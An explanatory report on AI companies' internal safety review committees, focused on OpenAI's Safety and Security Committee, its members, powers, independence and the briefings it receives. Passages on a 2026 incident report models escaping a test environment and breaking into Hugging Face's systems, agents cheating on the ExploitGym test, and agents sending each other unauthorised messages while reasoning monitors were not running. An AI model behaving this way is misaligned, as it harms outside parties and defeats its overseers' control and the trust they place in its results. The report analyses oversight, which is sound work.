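# Internal safety review committees at AI companies and what they report

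## What is an internal safety review committee at an AI company?

An internal safety review committee is a body inside an AI company, or on its board of directors, that reviews the company's safety procedures or the safety of its models. The best documented example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which the company's board formed on 28 May 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would first "evaluate and further develop" the company's processes and safeguards over the next 90 days. The committee would then present its recommendations to the full board, and after the board's review OpenAI would publish an update on those it had adopted.

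OpenAI promised to publish an update, but it did not promise to publish the committee's report, the recommendations the board rejected, or the evidence behind any recommendation. It also said the update would appear "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security", which let the company decide what to withhold.

Four directors led the new committee: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who was also OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of security, of alignment science and of the team that tests models for catastrophic risks. So at first, some of the people who ran the safeguards also reviewed them. Altman left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

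### Three forms of review

A company can assign safety review to directors, a group of employees, or one named person. The choice matters mostly because it determines whom the reviewer answers to.

A board committee consists of directors, who oversee the company's managers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) answers to the full board, which is now the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. For European purposes, a different board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the risks. A director with no job at the company does not depend on the chief executive for pay or promotion. But because such a director isn't there day to day, they learn most of what they know about the company from its managers.

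A management review group consists of employees who examine the safety evidence and advise the executives who decide on launches. OpenAI's is called the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. These reviewers know the models far better than most directors could, but they answer to the executives whose launches they assess. They also depend on the staff who run the tests, a job OpenAI gave to its Preparedness team in 2023. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it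 still exists.

The third form is a single responsible officer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company follows its own safety policy. Such an officer is an employee and so ordinarily answers to the chief executive, even if the officer can also report separately to the board. When one person holds the post, outsiders know whom to blame, but that person is also easy to overrule or replace.

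A company can combine these forms. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives make decisions, the SSC provides oversight, and the board can reverse the executives' decisions. OpenAI (2025) added in a February update on its voluntary commitments that the SSC can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The forms can also overlap. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decision the group needs, so when members disagree, the group's recommendation may be the chair's alone.

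### Reviewing a model and reviewing the procedures

These bodies do two quite different jobs, and company statements do not always make clear which one they describe.

One job of these committees is to review whether a particular model, with its protections, is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, the process is roughly as follows. Staff run automated tests and compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability, or asks for deeper testing if it cannot tell. If the model has reached that level, the group reviews a further report on the protections. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or propose stricter conditions, but leadership makes the decision.

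OpenAI has since moved some of this review to earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The paper says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC, but it does not specify which determinations either body sees.

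The other job is to review the company's procedures as a whole: whether it runs the right tests, whether the rules are strict enough, and whether bad news reaches senior leaders. The SSC spent its first 90 days on this job, which also recurs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, commits the company to assessing the framework at least once every 12 months. The company will present material changes to the SSC and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days.

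A committee could apply the company's rules faultlessly to every model even though the rules are too weak, or it could approve excellent rules that a team then skips in the rush to launch. In either case, the company could truthfully say that the committee reviewed its safety work.

### Frameworks, thresholds, safeguards and controls

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and for the safeguards each level of danger requires. OpenAI's main one is the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version covers three areas of ability: biology and chemistry that could help someone make weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document, uses a much lower threshold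 of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, so a risk can count under it but not under the Preparedness Framework. Both documents can change, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework again.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical. For cyberattacks, a model counts as Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help.

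In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI reported that it had tightened its security requirements and paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet them. By 1 September it had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to meet the threshold. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Whether a partial pause satisfies that rule when the company suspects the level but has not confirmed it is a matter of judgment. A review body exists largely to give a second opinion on such judgments.

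A safeguard is any measure that makes a dangerous ability less likely to lead to harm. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, using a monitoring system to catch such requests when the model fails to refuse them, and restricting a model to users whose identity the company has checked.

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one with o1, for example. For major releases, OpenAI has promised to disclose the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise this information. A system card is the company's account of the model and need not include anything about what a committee asked, doubted or objected to.

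The last distinction, between a control's design and its operation, comes from auditing. A control is a rule or mechanism meant to prevent or catch a failure. A reviewer can assess its design by asking whether it would work if people followed it, and its operation by asking whether people did follow it and it worked over some period.

The Preparedness Framework, for example, includes a rule that more than one person should approve any change to critical infrastructure. To check the rule's design, a reviewer reads it and looks for ways around it, such as an emergency procedure that lets an engineer act alone. A careful reader can do this in an afternoon. To check the rule's operation, the reviewer samples, say, 100 changes from the past six months and counts how many had the required approvals. This requires access to records covering a period long enough for the control to have had a chance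 to fail. Security audits under the common standard SOC 2 make the same distinction. A Type I report covers design at a single date, while a Type II report also covers operation over a period. OpenAI undergoes Type II audits of its information security.

### Where the committees came from

Google had earlier tried a committee of outsiders. On 26 March 2019 its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to review the company's AI projects and plans (MIT Technology Review, 2019). Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) listed eight members, mostly academics, including a former US deputy secretary of state and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss matters such as facial recognition and fairness, and Google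 planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

Within a week, one person had declined the invitation and Google employees had petitioned against another, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google ended the council in a note at the top of the web page that had announced it. The dispute was over who the members were, but the council would have been weak with any members, because Google had asked it for perspectives rather than decisions and could end it at any time.

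OpenAI first gave a safety role to its existing board. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several of the directors behind the dismissal stepped down. A month later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) created the Safety Advisory Group, made the company's leadership the default decision-maker, and allowed the board to reverse leadership's decisions (Reuters, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, 2023). The board could therefore formally overrule managers on the release of a model five months before the SSC existed. Whether directors would ever use this power was less certain, given how their dismissal of Altman had ended.

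OpenAI created the SSC after its Superalignment research team collapsed. The company had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, posted "I resigned" on 14 May 2024, immediately after the other leader, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, announced his departure. That Friday Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

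In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said that it received nothing close to the promised 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Most of the sources thought the shortage had worsened after the November crisis, while one said it dated from the team's first days. According to one source, OpenAI never set out how to calculate the 20% or how to spread it over the four years of the pledge. Without an agreed measure, nobody outside the company could have shown that it was falling short until insiders talked.

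Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, criticised OpenAI's governance in *The Economist* on 26 May, and the board formed the SSC two days later (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board After Dissolving Safety Team*, 2024). OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither the departures nor the criticism, and focused on the company's next frontier model, which had just begun training. The timing strongly suggests that the committee was partly a reply to the critics, but it did not replace the dissolved Superalignment team. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrongly described it as a new team "with the same charge" as the old one. Superalignment did research on a technical problem, whereas the SSC makes recommendations to directors, and forming it did not put any researchers back to work on that problem.

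### What outsiders want to know

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the SSC in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that outsiders should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

For a review body, that comes down to four questions. Which test results, records and members of staff did it see, and how long before the decision? What did it find, and against what standard? What did it decide, or advise others to decide? What did the company then do differently? The update that OpenAI promised in May 2024 would answer part of the third question. A list of adopted recommendations shows what a board has agreed to, but the company may still have changed nothing months later.

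## Who sits on these committees, and what can they decide?

At most of the large AI developers, executives decide whether to release a model, and the people who review its safety advise them. OpenAI is a partial exception because its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release. OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that the committee will keep this power. How effective the power is depends on who the committee's members are and whether they have the time and staff to use it.

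### OpenAI's layers of review

OpenAI's models go first to the Safety Advisory Group, a management review group. Its review starts when the company plans a deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold and that no existing safeguards report covers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives examples, including every frontier model meant for outside release and any agent that is a big step up in ability, even if only employees will use it. A change to an old model, such as letting customers retrain it, can also count. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides, and a model that isn't covered gets no review under the framework. The group also approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a particular ability could lead to mass harm.

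The group only advises on the launch itself, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI must document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information. So if an executive overrules the group, there is a record inside the company, but outsiders have no right to see it.

The framework does not list the group's members. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired it in 2025, and the company expects the post to rotate.

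The staff who supply much of the group's evidence now answer to someone who is also responsible for research. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Next Web counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. A decent argument for this arrangement is that safety staff who work beside researchers hear about problems earlier, but a disagreement between the two sides may be settled by one manager without reaching the group.

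OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) states that company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on the safety tests for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on current models, including how they behave after release, and can demand information from the company's leadership.

### The other developers

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff write up a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Individual releases do not need either body's approval, but the Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the board consults it before approving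 changes to the policy.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 while also serving as chief science officer. He therefore helped lead the same research that he checked for compliance with the company's rules. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so details of the 2025 procedure may no longer apply.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of employees. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, when early-warning tests suggest that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of ability, staff write a response plan for one or more councils to approve. One is the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. Another is the Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired in 2025 by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who ran the company's responsibility work. Approving plans gives the councils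 more power than advising would, but they are still managers approving other managers' plans. The framework also doesn't specify which council acts in a given case.

Little is public about the remaining three companies. Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves deployment decisions to the executives in charge of its AI governance, or to their delegates, and commits the company to pausing if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Under Meta's 2025 framework, senior decision-makers are to withhold a model that reaches the "high" risk level and stop developing one that reaches "critical". xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, published a framework in August 2025 that assigns particular risks to individual employees and describes no standing committee. None of the three frameworks gives directors the power to stop a particular release.

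| Company and body | Who appoints it | What starts a review | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | A deployment that may reach a new threshold | Advises |
| OpenAI: chief executive or delegate | Company board | The group's recommendation | Decides, with or without the group |
| OpenAI: SSC | Nonprofit's board | Major releases, or its own request | Can require safeguards, delay or halt |
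| Anthropic (2025): chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board appoints the chief executive; procedure for the officer not public | Report on abilities or safeguards | Decide together |
| Anthropic (2025): board and Trust | Trust and shareholders elect directors; trustees choose their successors | Notice of the decision | Board approves policy changes; Trust elects directors |
| Google DeepMind (2025): internal councils | Not public | Early-warning result | Approve the response plan |
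| Microsoft (2025): executives or delegates | Company | Signs of a high-risk ability | Decide, and can pause |
| Meta (2025): senior decision-makers | Not public | Risk assessment of a frontier model | Can withhold a model or stop its development |
| xAI (2025): individual risk owners | Not public | Not public | Manage assigned risks; no published power to halt |

Companies could change almost every arrangement in this table by editing their own policies, but OpenAI cannot do that as easily with the SSC.

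### What the restructuring agreements give the SSC

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission. It made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, so that they would not object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the promises to California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar promises to Delaware.

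Under the strongest clause, the SSC may require measures to reduce a risk, up to stopping the release of a model or system, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's thresholds are about catastrophes, so a chatbot that damages its users' mental health could pass every test in the Preparedness Framework, and the SSC could still stop it. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, described its remit as "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that come with widely used AI.

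Another clause requires the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right means that a release waits until the committee agrees. A power to halt is much weaker for a group of part-time directors, because the release goes ahead unless they object in time. The agreement leaves unclear which of these the SSC has, because it adds that the right should be "consistent with current practice". In 2024, OpenAI described that practice as an authority to delay releases, which sounds more like the power to halt.

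The agreements also bar the company's board from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. The board may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. This is unusual for a for-profit company, whose directors would ordinarily consider lost revenue when deciding whether to accept a delay.

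The chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the company, so Kolter has no vote on the company's board and no duty to its shareholders. The chair can still observe all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety.

OpenAI must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called a "loss of control" in about 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

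### Powers that nobody outside can read in full

Two documents define the committee's authority in detail, and OpenAI has published neither. One is a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced that the SSC would become independent. The other is the contract behind the approval right. OpenAI had to give this contract to the California Attorney General but not to the public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to release the resolution and the relevant wording of the contract.

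The definition of "safety and security" is missing, and a 2026 incident shows why that matters. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 4 July, before the attack, OpenAI's agents had crashed an internal server. The company patched it and restarted its cyberattack tests three days later. It is unclear whether the restart needed the SSC's approval. The agreement covers safety processes for "model development and deployment", and testing an unreleased model is surely part of development. But no committee of directors could approve every restart of a test. Presumably the SSC's right of approval covers the rules for such decisions and a few large decisions. If the line between these and other decisions is defined anywhere, it is in the unpublished papers.

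OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is also out of date. It lets the SSC review decisions but gives the power to reverse them to the full board. It predates the agreements and, as Not For Private Gain points out, reflects neither the new corporate structure nor the committee's power to halt a release. The later commitment to the attorneys general should prevail over a company policy, but an employee who relied on the framework would be misled about who can stop a launch. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

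The committee's formal role in setting the rules also looks weaker than it once did. In September 2024, OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and the company's leadership decides on them. Under OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, the company presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The committee may still approve all of these changes in practice, but the published rules now commit the company only to showing them to the committee.

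### Who has served on the SSC

When OpenAI's safety committee started in May 2024, it had nine members, including chief executive Sam Altman and five employees, most of whom led teams under review. OpenAI said it would also consult outside experts and named two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, though Joyce was already advising the company on security.

Two directors joined the committee during the 90-day review. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models robust, joined in August, when OpenAI still listed Altman, its chief executive, as a member. So Altman had taken part in the review that recommended making the committee independent.

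In September 2024 the SSC shrank to four directors. Kolter became chair, and the other members were Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman, the employees and Bret Taylor, the chair of the full board, left the committee. The change removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also removed most of the committee's technical knowledge, leaving Kolter as the only professional AI researcher. Review bodies often face this trade-off because the people who understand a new system best tend to be the ones who built it.

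The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, eased that problem in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then evaluated frontier models for the US government. If the four earlier members have all stayed, the committee now has five members, two of them specialists in AI safety.

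In a statement on joining, Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these were subjective guesses. Christiano also said that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that taking the seat was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. A board that wanted a quiet committee would probably have chosen someone else, though a board can still outvote a critic it appoints.

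Like the other members, Christiano has another job. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. At the center, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That deals with the conflict of interest, but it leaves the government without an experienced evaluator for this work.

Christiano sits only on the nonprofit's board and observes the company's board without a vote. The agreements also required that, within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit have a second director, besides the SSC's chair, who did not serve on the company's board. Delaware's version requires at least two such directors, counting the chair, and Kolter and Christiano plainly meet it. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). "Current" could mean somebody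 already on the board in October 2025, and OpenAI seemed to read it that way in *Our structure*, which said a second director would "transition" to serving only the nonprofit. Nobody is known to have done that. The clause was presumably meant to give the nonprofit a second director with no duties to the company, and a newcomer serves that purpose at least as well.

### How independent is the committee?

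The most obvious weakness is that two boards that are supposed to check each other have nearly the same members. The published list named eight directors of the nonprofit, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, the head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the financial company BNY, to both boards. Counting Christiano, the nonprofit now has eleven directors if nobody has left, and nine of them serve on both boards. Three of the SSC's five members also serve on both, so they can outvote the other two if the committee decides by simple majority.

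OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and the business advancing together. This has some merit, since two boards with no members in common could spend their time fighting, and the nonprofit's directors might learn little about the company they control. But a board that never causes friction provides little oversight. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the nonprofit's ultimate power, to appoint and remove the company's directors, is close to meaningless if the people holding it are loyal mainly to the company. The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, which seems a modest remedy.

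The overlap is less damaging on safety than on other matters, because in law the members' two roles do not conflict there. As directors of the nonprofit, the SSC's members owe their duty to the mission, and those who also serve on the company's board must consider only the mission when they deal with a safety issue there. But this protection applies only once somebody has classified the issue as one of safety. A decision to launch a month early to beat a competitor could reach the board as a commercial question, and the directors could then consider shareholders' interests too. This is another reason why the unpublished definition of "safety and security" matters.

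Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that the companies run by Vélez and Vince are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, and argues that a majority of the directors have business links that could affect their judgment. Neither Vélez nor Vince was on the SSC when they joined the boards. D'Angelo is on the committee, and his company, Quora, runs Poe, a service that sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides which directors meet that test.

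The nonprofit has its own financial interest in the company. When the restructuring closed, it held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed and could bias the SSC's decisions on releases. The concern is fair, but the effect is probably small compared with that of a personal shareholding. The money would go to a charity, and a catastrophe caused by a rushed release would be unlikely to help the share price.

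Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the nonprofit opposed a removal and votes were proportional to the stakes at closing, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. Kolter and Christiano have no seats on the company's board, so shareholders can't remove them this way, which may be the best feature of their position for stopping a profitable launch.

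Capacity is also a problem. All the members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anybody to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. As of September 2026, the nonprofit had no chief executive. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". This suggests that Taylor, who chairs both boards, thinks of safety as mainly the company's job, but it is limited evidence because he was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit was never supposed to do.

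The nonprofit could fix this without anyone's permission. Under the agreement with California, the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to the company's models, research and employees. If the two disagree about what is needed, the decision of the nonprofit's board "shall control". A committee would therefore have a strong claim to five full-time engineers if it wanted them to check what managers told it. If the committee has no staff, either it has not asked for them or the nonprofit's board has not backed its request.

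Even so, the SSC has access that no outside critic has. Its chair attends the company's board meetings, and its members can question the safety teams and demand documents before a launch, while outsiders mostly learn about a model once it is public. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. The attorneys general can also act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties, which gives those directors a legal reason to take the work seriously.

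On balance, the SSC looks independent enough to refuse a release that its members know to be dangerous, but it is less clear that they would know. With good evidence, even a director with a conflict of interest may refuse, since a disaster would also ruin the company. But directors who see only the managers' slides can't do much, even if they have no conflict. More staff would therefore probably help the committee more than another change of members.

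### Internal audit as a remedy

Part-time directors in other industries have long depended on managers for information, and companies usually address this with an internal audit unit. This permanent team tests whether the company's risk controls work and reports the results to the board rather than to the managers who run those controls. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in 2023 that companies trying to build AGI need such a unit.

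Risk managers often describe a company as having three lines of defence. At an AI developer, the first would be the teams that train and release models and are responsible for doing so safely. The second would be the safety specialists who write the rules, run tests and advise, and the third would be internal audit, which checks the other two. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs to the second line, since it helps set the rules and recommends what to do about each model. Outside auditors examine OpenAI's information security, but the company has not described a permanent unit that audits its safety work as a whole and reports to directors.

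Schuett expects auditors to find faults in how a company manages risk and to give the board a more accurate picture of the danger than managers alone would. The company would also show outsiders that it follows accepted practice. Employees could raise concerns outside their own chain of command, which is very useful when the concern is about a launch their manager wants.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates what such a unit might catch. OpenAI had monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it later acknowledged that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An auditor could have compared a list of every test running that month with the monitoring logs and reported the gap to the SSC. This work is dull and needs no great insight into AI, but it does need somebody with access to the logs and no stake in the answer. If OpenAI's rules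 did not require monitoring on those tests, the auditor would have had to challenge the design of the control instead of its operation. That would have been harder, because it would have meant telling the safety specialists that their rule was wrong.

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, costs money, and depends on auditors who can spot weak practices and are willing to report them. Schuett also acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits, and presents the audit unit as an extra layer of defence that would not be sufficient by itself. The lack of evidence is the most serious of these points because it leaves the case resting largely on the experience of other industries, and banks with internal auditors have still failed. But the proposal costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a board with no independent source of information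 needs little proof to justify getting one.

An internal audit unit would be hard to staff. Few people can tell whether a dangerous-capability test was any good, and many of them already work on the teams the unit would audit. If they moved to the unit, they would be auditing their own work, at least for a while. The audit profession's standards presume that auditors cannot be objective about an activity they were responsible for within the previous year, which is a long time at an AI company. A sensible unit would probably combine career auditors, who know how to sample records and write up findings, with researchers on temporary assignment who do not audit their old projects.

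Pace is another difficulty, because a traditional audit can take months and developers may release several models in that time. The unit could not examine every model before launch, and if it tried, it would become a second Safety Advisory Group. It would do better to test the controls that many models share. The Preparedness Framework anticipates that most deployments will reuse safeguards from earlier ones, so a single audit of the system that detects attempts to build biological weapons, for example, could inform a series of decisions.

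Internal auditors normally report to a board's audit committee, which approves the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit so that an annoyed executive cannot simply fire them. At OpenAI, the auditors could report to either of two committees. The conventional choice would be the Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors that the agreements require the company's board to have. But the SSC, on the nonprofit's side, holds the power to halt a release, and under that arrangement it would receive the auditors' reports second-hand, mainly through Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see. The nonprofit could instead use its claim on the company's staff to have the auditors report directly to the SSC.

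## What information reaches a committee before it decides?

Most of what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) learns about a new model has been summarized several times as it passes from the testers to the Safety Advisory Group, the executives and finally the directors. Each summary leaves things out, usually with good reason, since part-time directors cannot read thousands of test transcripts. But a committee can judge only what it hears about, and in the summer of 2026 some warnings at OpenAI did not reach even the managers dealing with the problem.

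### One model's path through OpenAI

When an OpenAI model may be good enough at cyberattacks to reach the High threshold, staff first test its abilities and then write a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The report includes the model's scores, which may not show how the model earned them. For example, one of OpenAI's tests, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes runs from July 2026 in which most of the agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) already had the right answer because they had cheated. OpenAI's grading program did not check how an agent had found its answer, so an agent that cheated could pass.

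The failures in such a table can be just as misleading. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. When agents began sending each other unauthorised messages, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. Someone reading only the scores would have seen zeros for these tasks, while the transcripts showed that the agents kept trying, using increasingly risky methods.

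The Safety Advisory Group then compares the results with the thresholds. The evidence is usually uncertain, but the framework requires an answer, and recording a model as "below High" doesn't show whether it narrowly missed the threshold or fell far short. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was more useful than a yes or no would have been.

If the model does reach High, staff write a second report on its safeguards. The test conditions are the detail a summary of that report is most likely to omit. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses. The agents in July had run without either, so a director could not have used that figure to judge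 the risk they posed.

The group's recommendation then goes to the executives. By this point a long technical argument has become a choice among a few options. The recommendation can easily leave out doubts within the group and any mention of tests that staff had no time to run.

Company leaders then brief the SSC. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported that the committee reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, before its launch in 2024. Whether directors usually get the full reports or a set of slides is not public. Either way, the people describing the evidence work for the company that wants to launch, and even honest people tend to describe a risk as acceptable when they have just decided that it is.

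Kolter testified that, besides the two formal requests for a delay, members had "many other times" asked for information or more data before a final review, and that this had held up the model. Not For Private Gain notes that he also testified that the company had not resisted. This sworn, first-hand testimony is the best public sign that the SSC does more than listen. But directors can only ask for more data about a problem they know about. If a briefing never mentions that agents have been messaging each other, directors are unlikely to ask a question that would reveal it.

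In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to reassess its safeguards after a release if new evidence appears, and the SSC still gets its regular reports. But this reporting turned out to have a serious gap, because a research model that the company never intends to release may be left out of both the launch briefing and the later reports.

OpenAI has since changed how it presents some of its evidence. In November 2026 it reported that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. A safety case shows which test each conclusion depends on, so it should give directors a fuller account of the evidence than a slide does, provided that they receive the whole case.

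Anthropic's route was shorter, at least under the 2025 version of its policy. Before going ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust the underlying report and the feedback they had received from inside and outside the company. The directors were therefore supposed to see objections in close to their original form. On paper, this gave Anthropic's board better documents than the SSC, but it had less power to act on them because individual releases did not require its approval.

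### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's directors had trouble with briefings before the SSC existed. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before public release. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist*, describes two episodes from around the end of 2022.

When OpenAI's board was discussing three contentious additions to GPT-4, Sam Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one.

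In the second, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where executives had not mentioned it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's technology, but later confirmed Kokotajlo's account.

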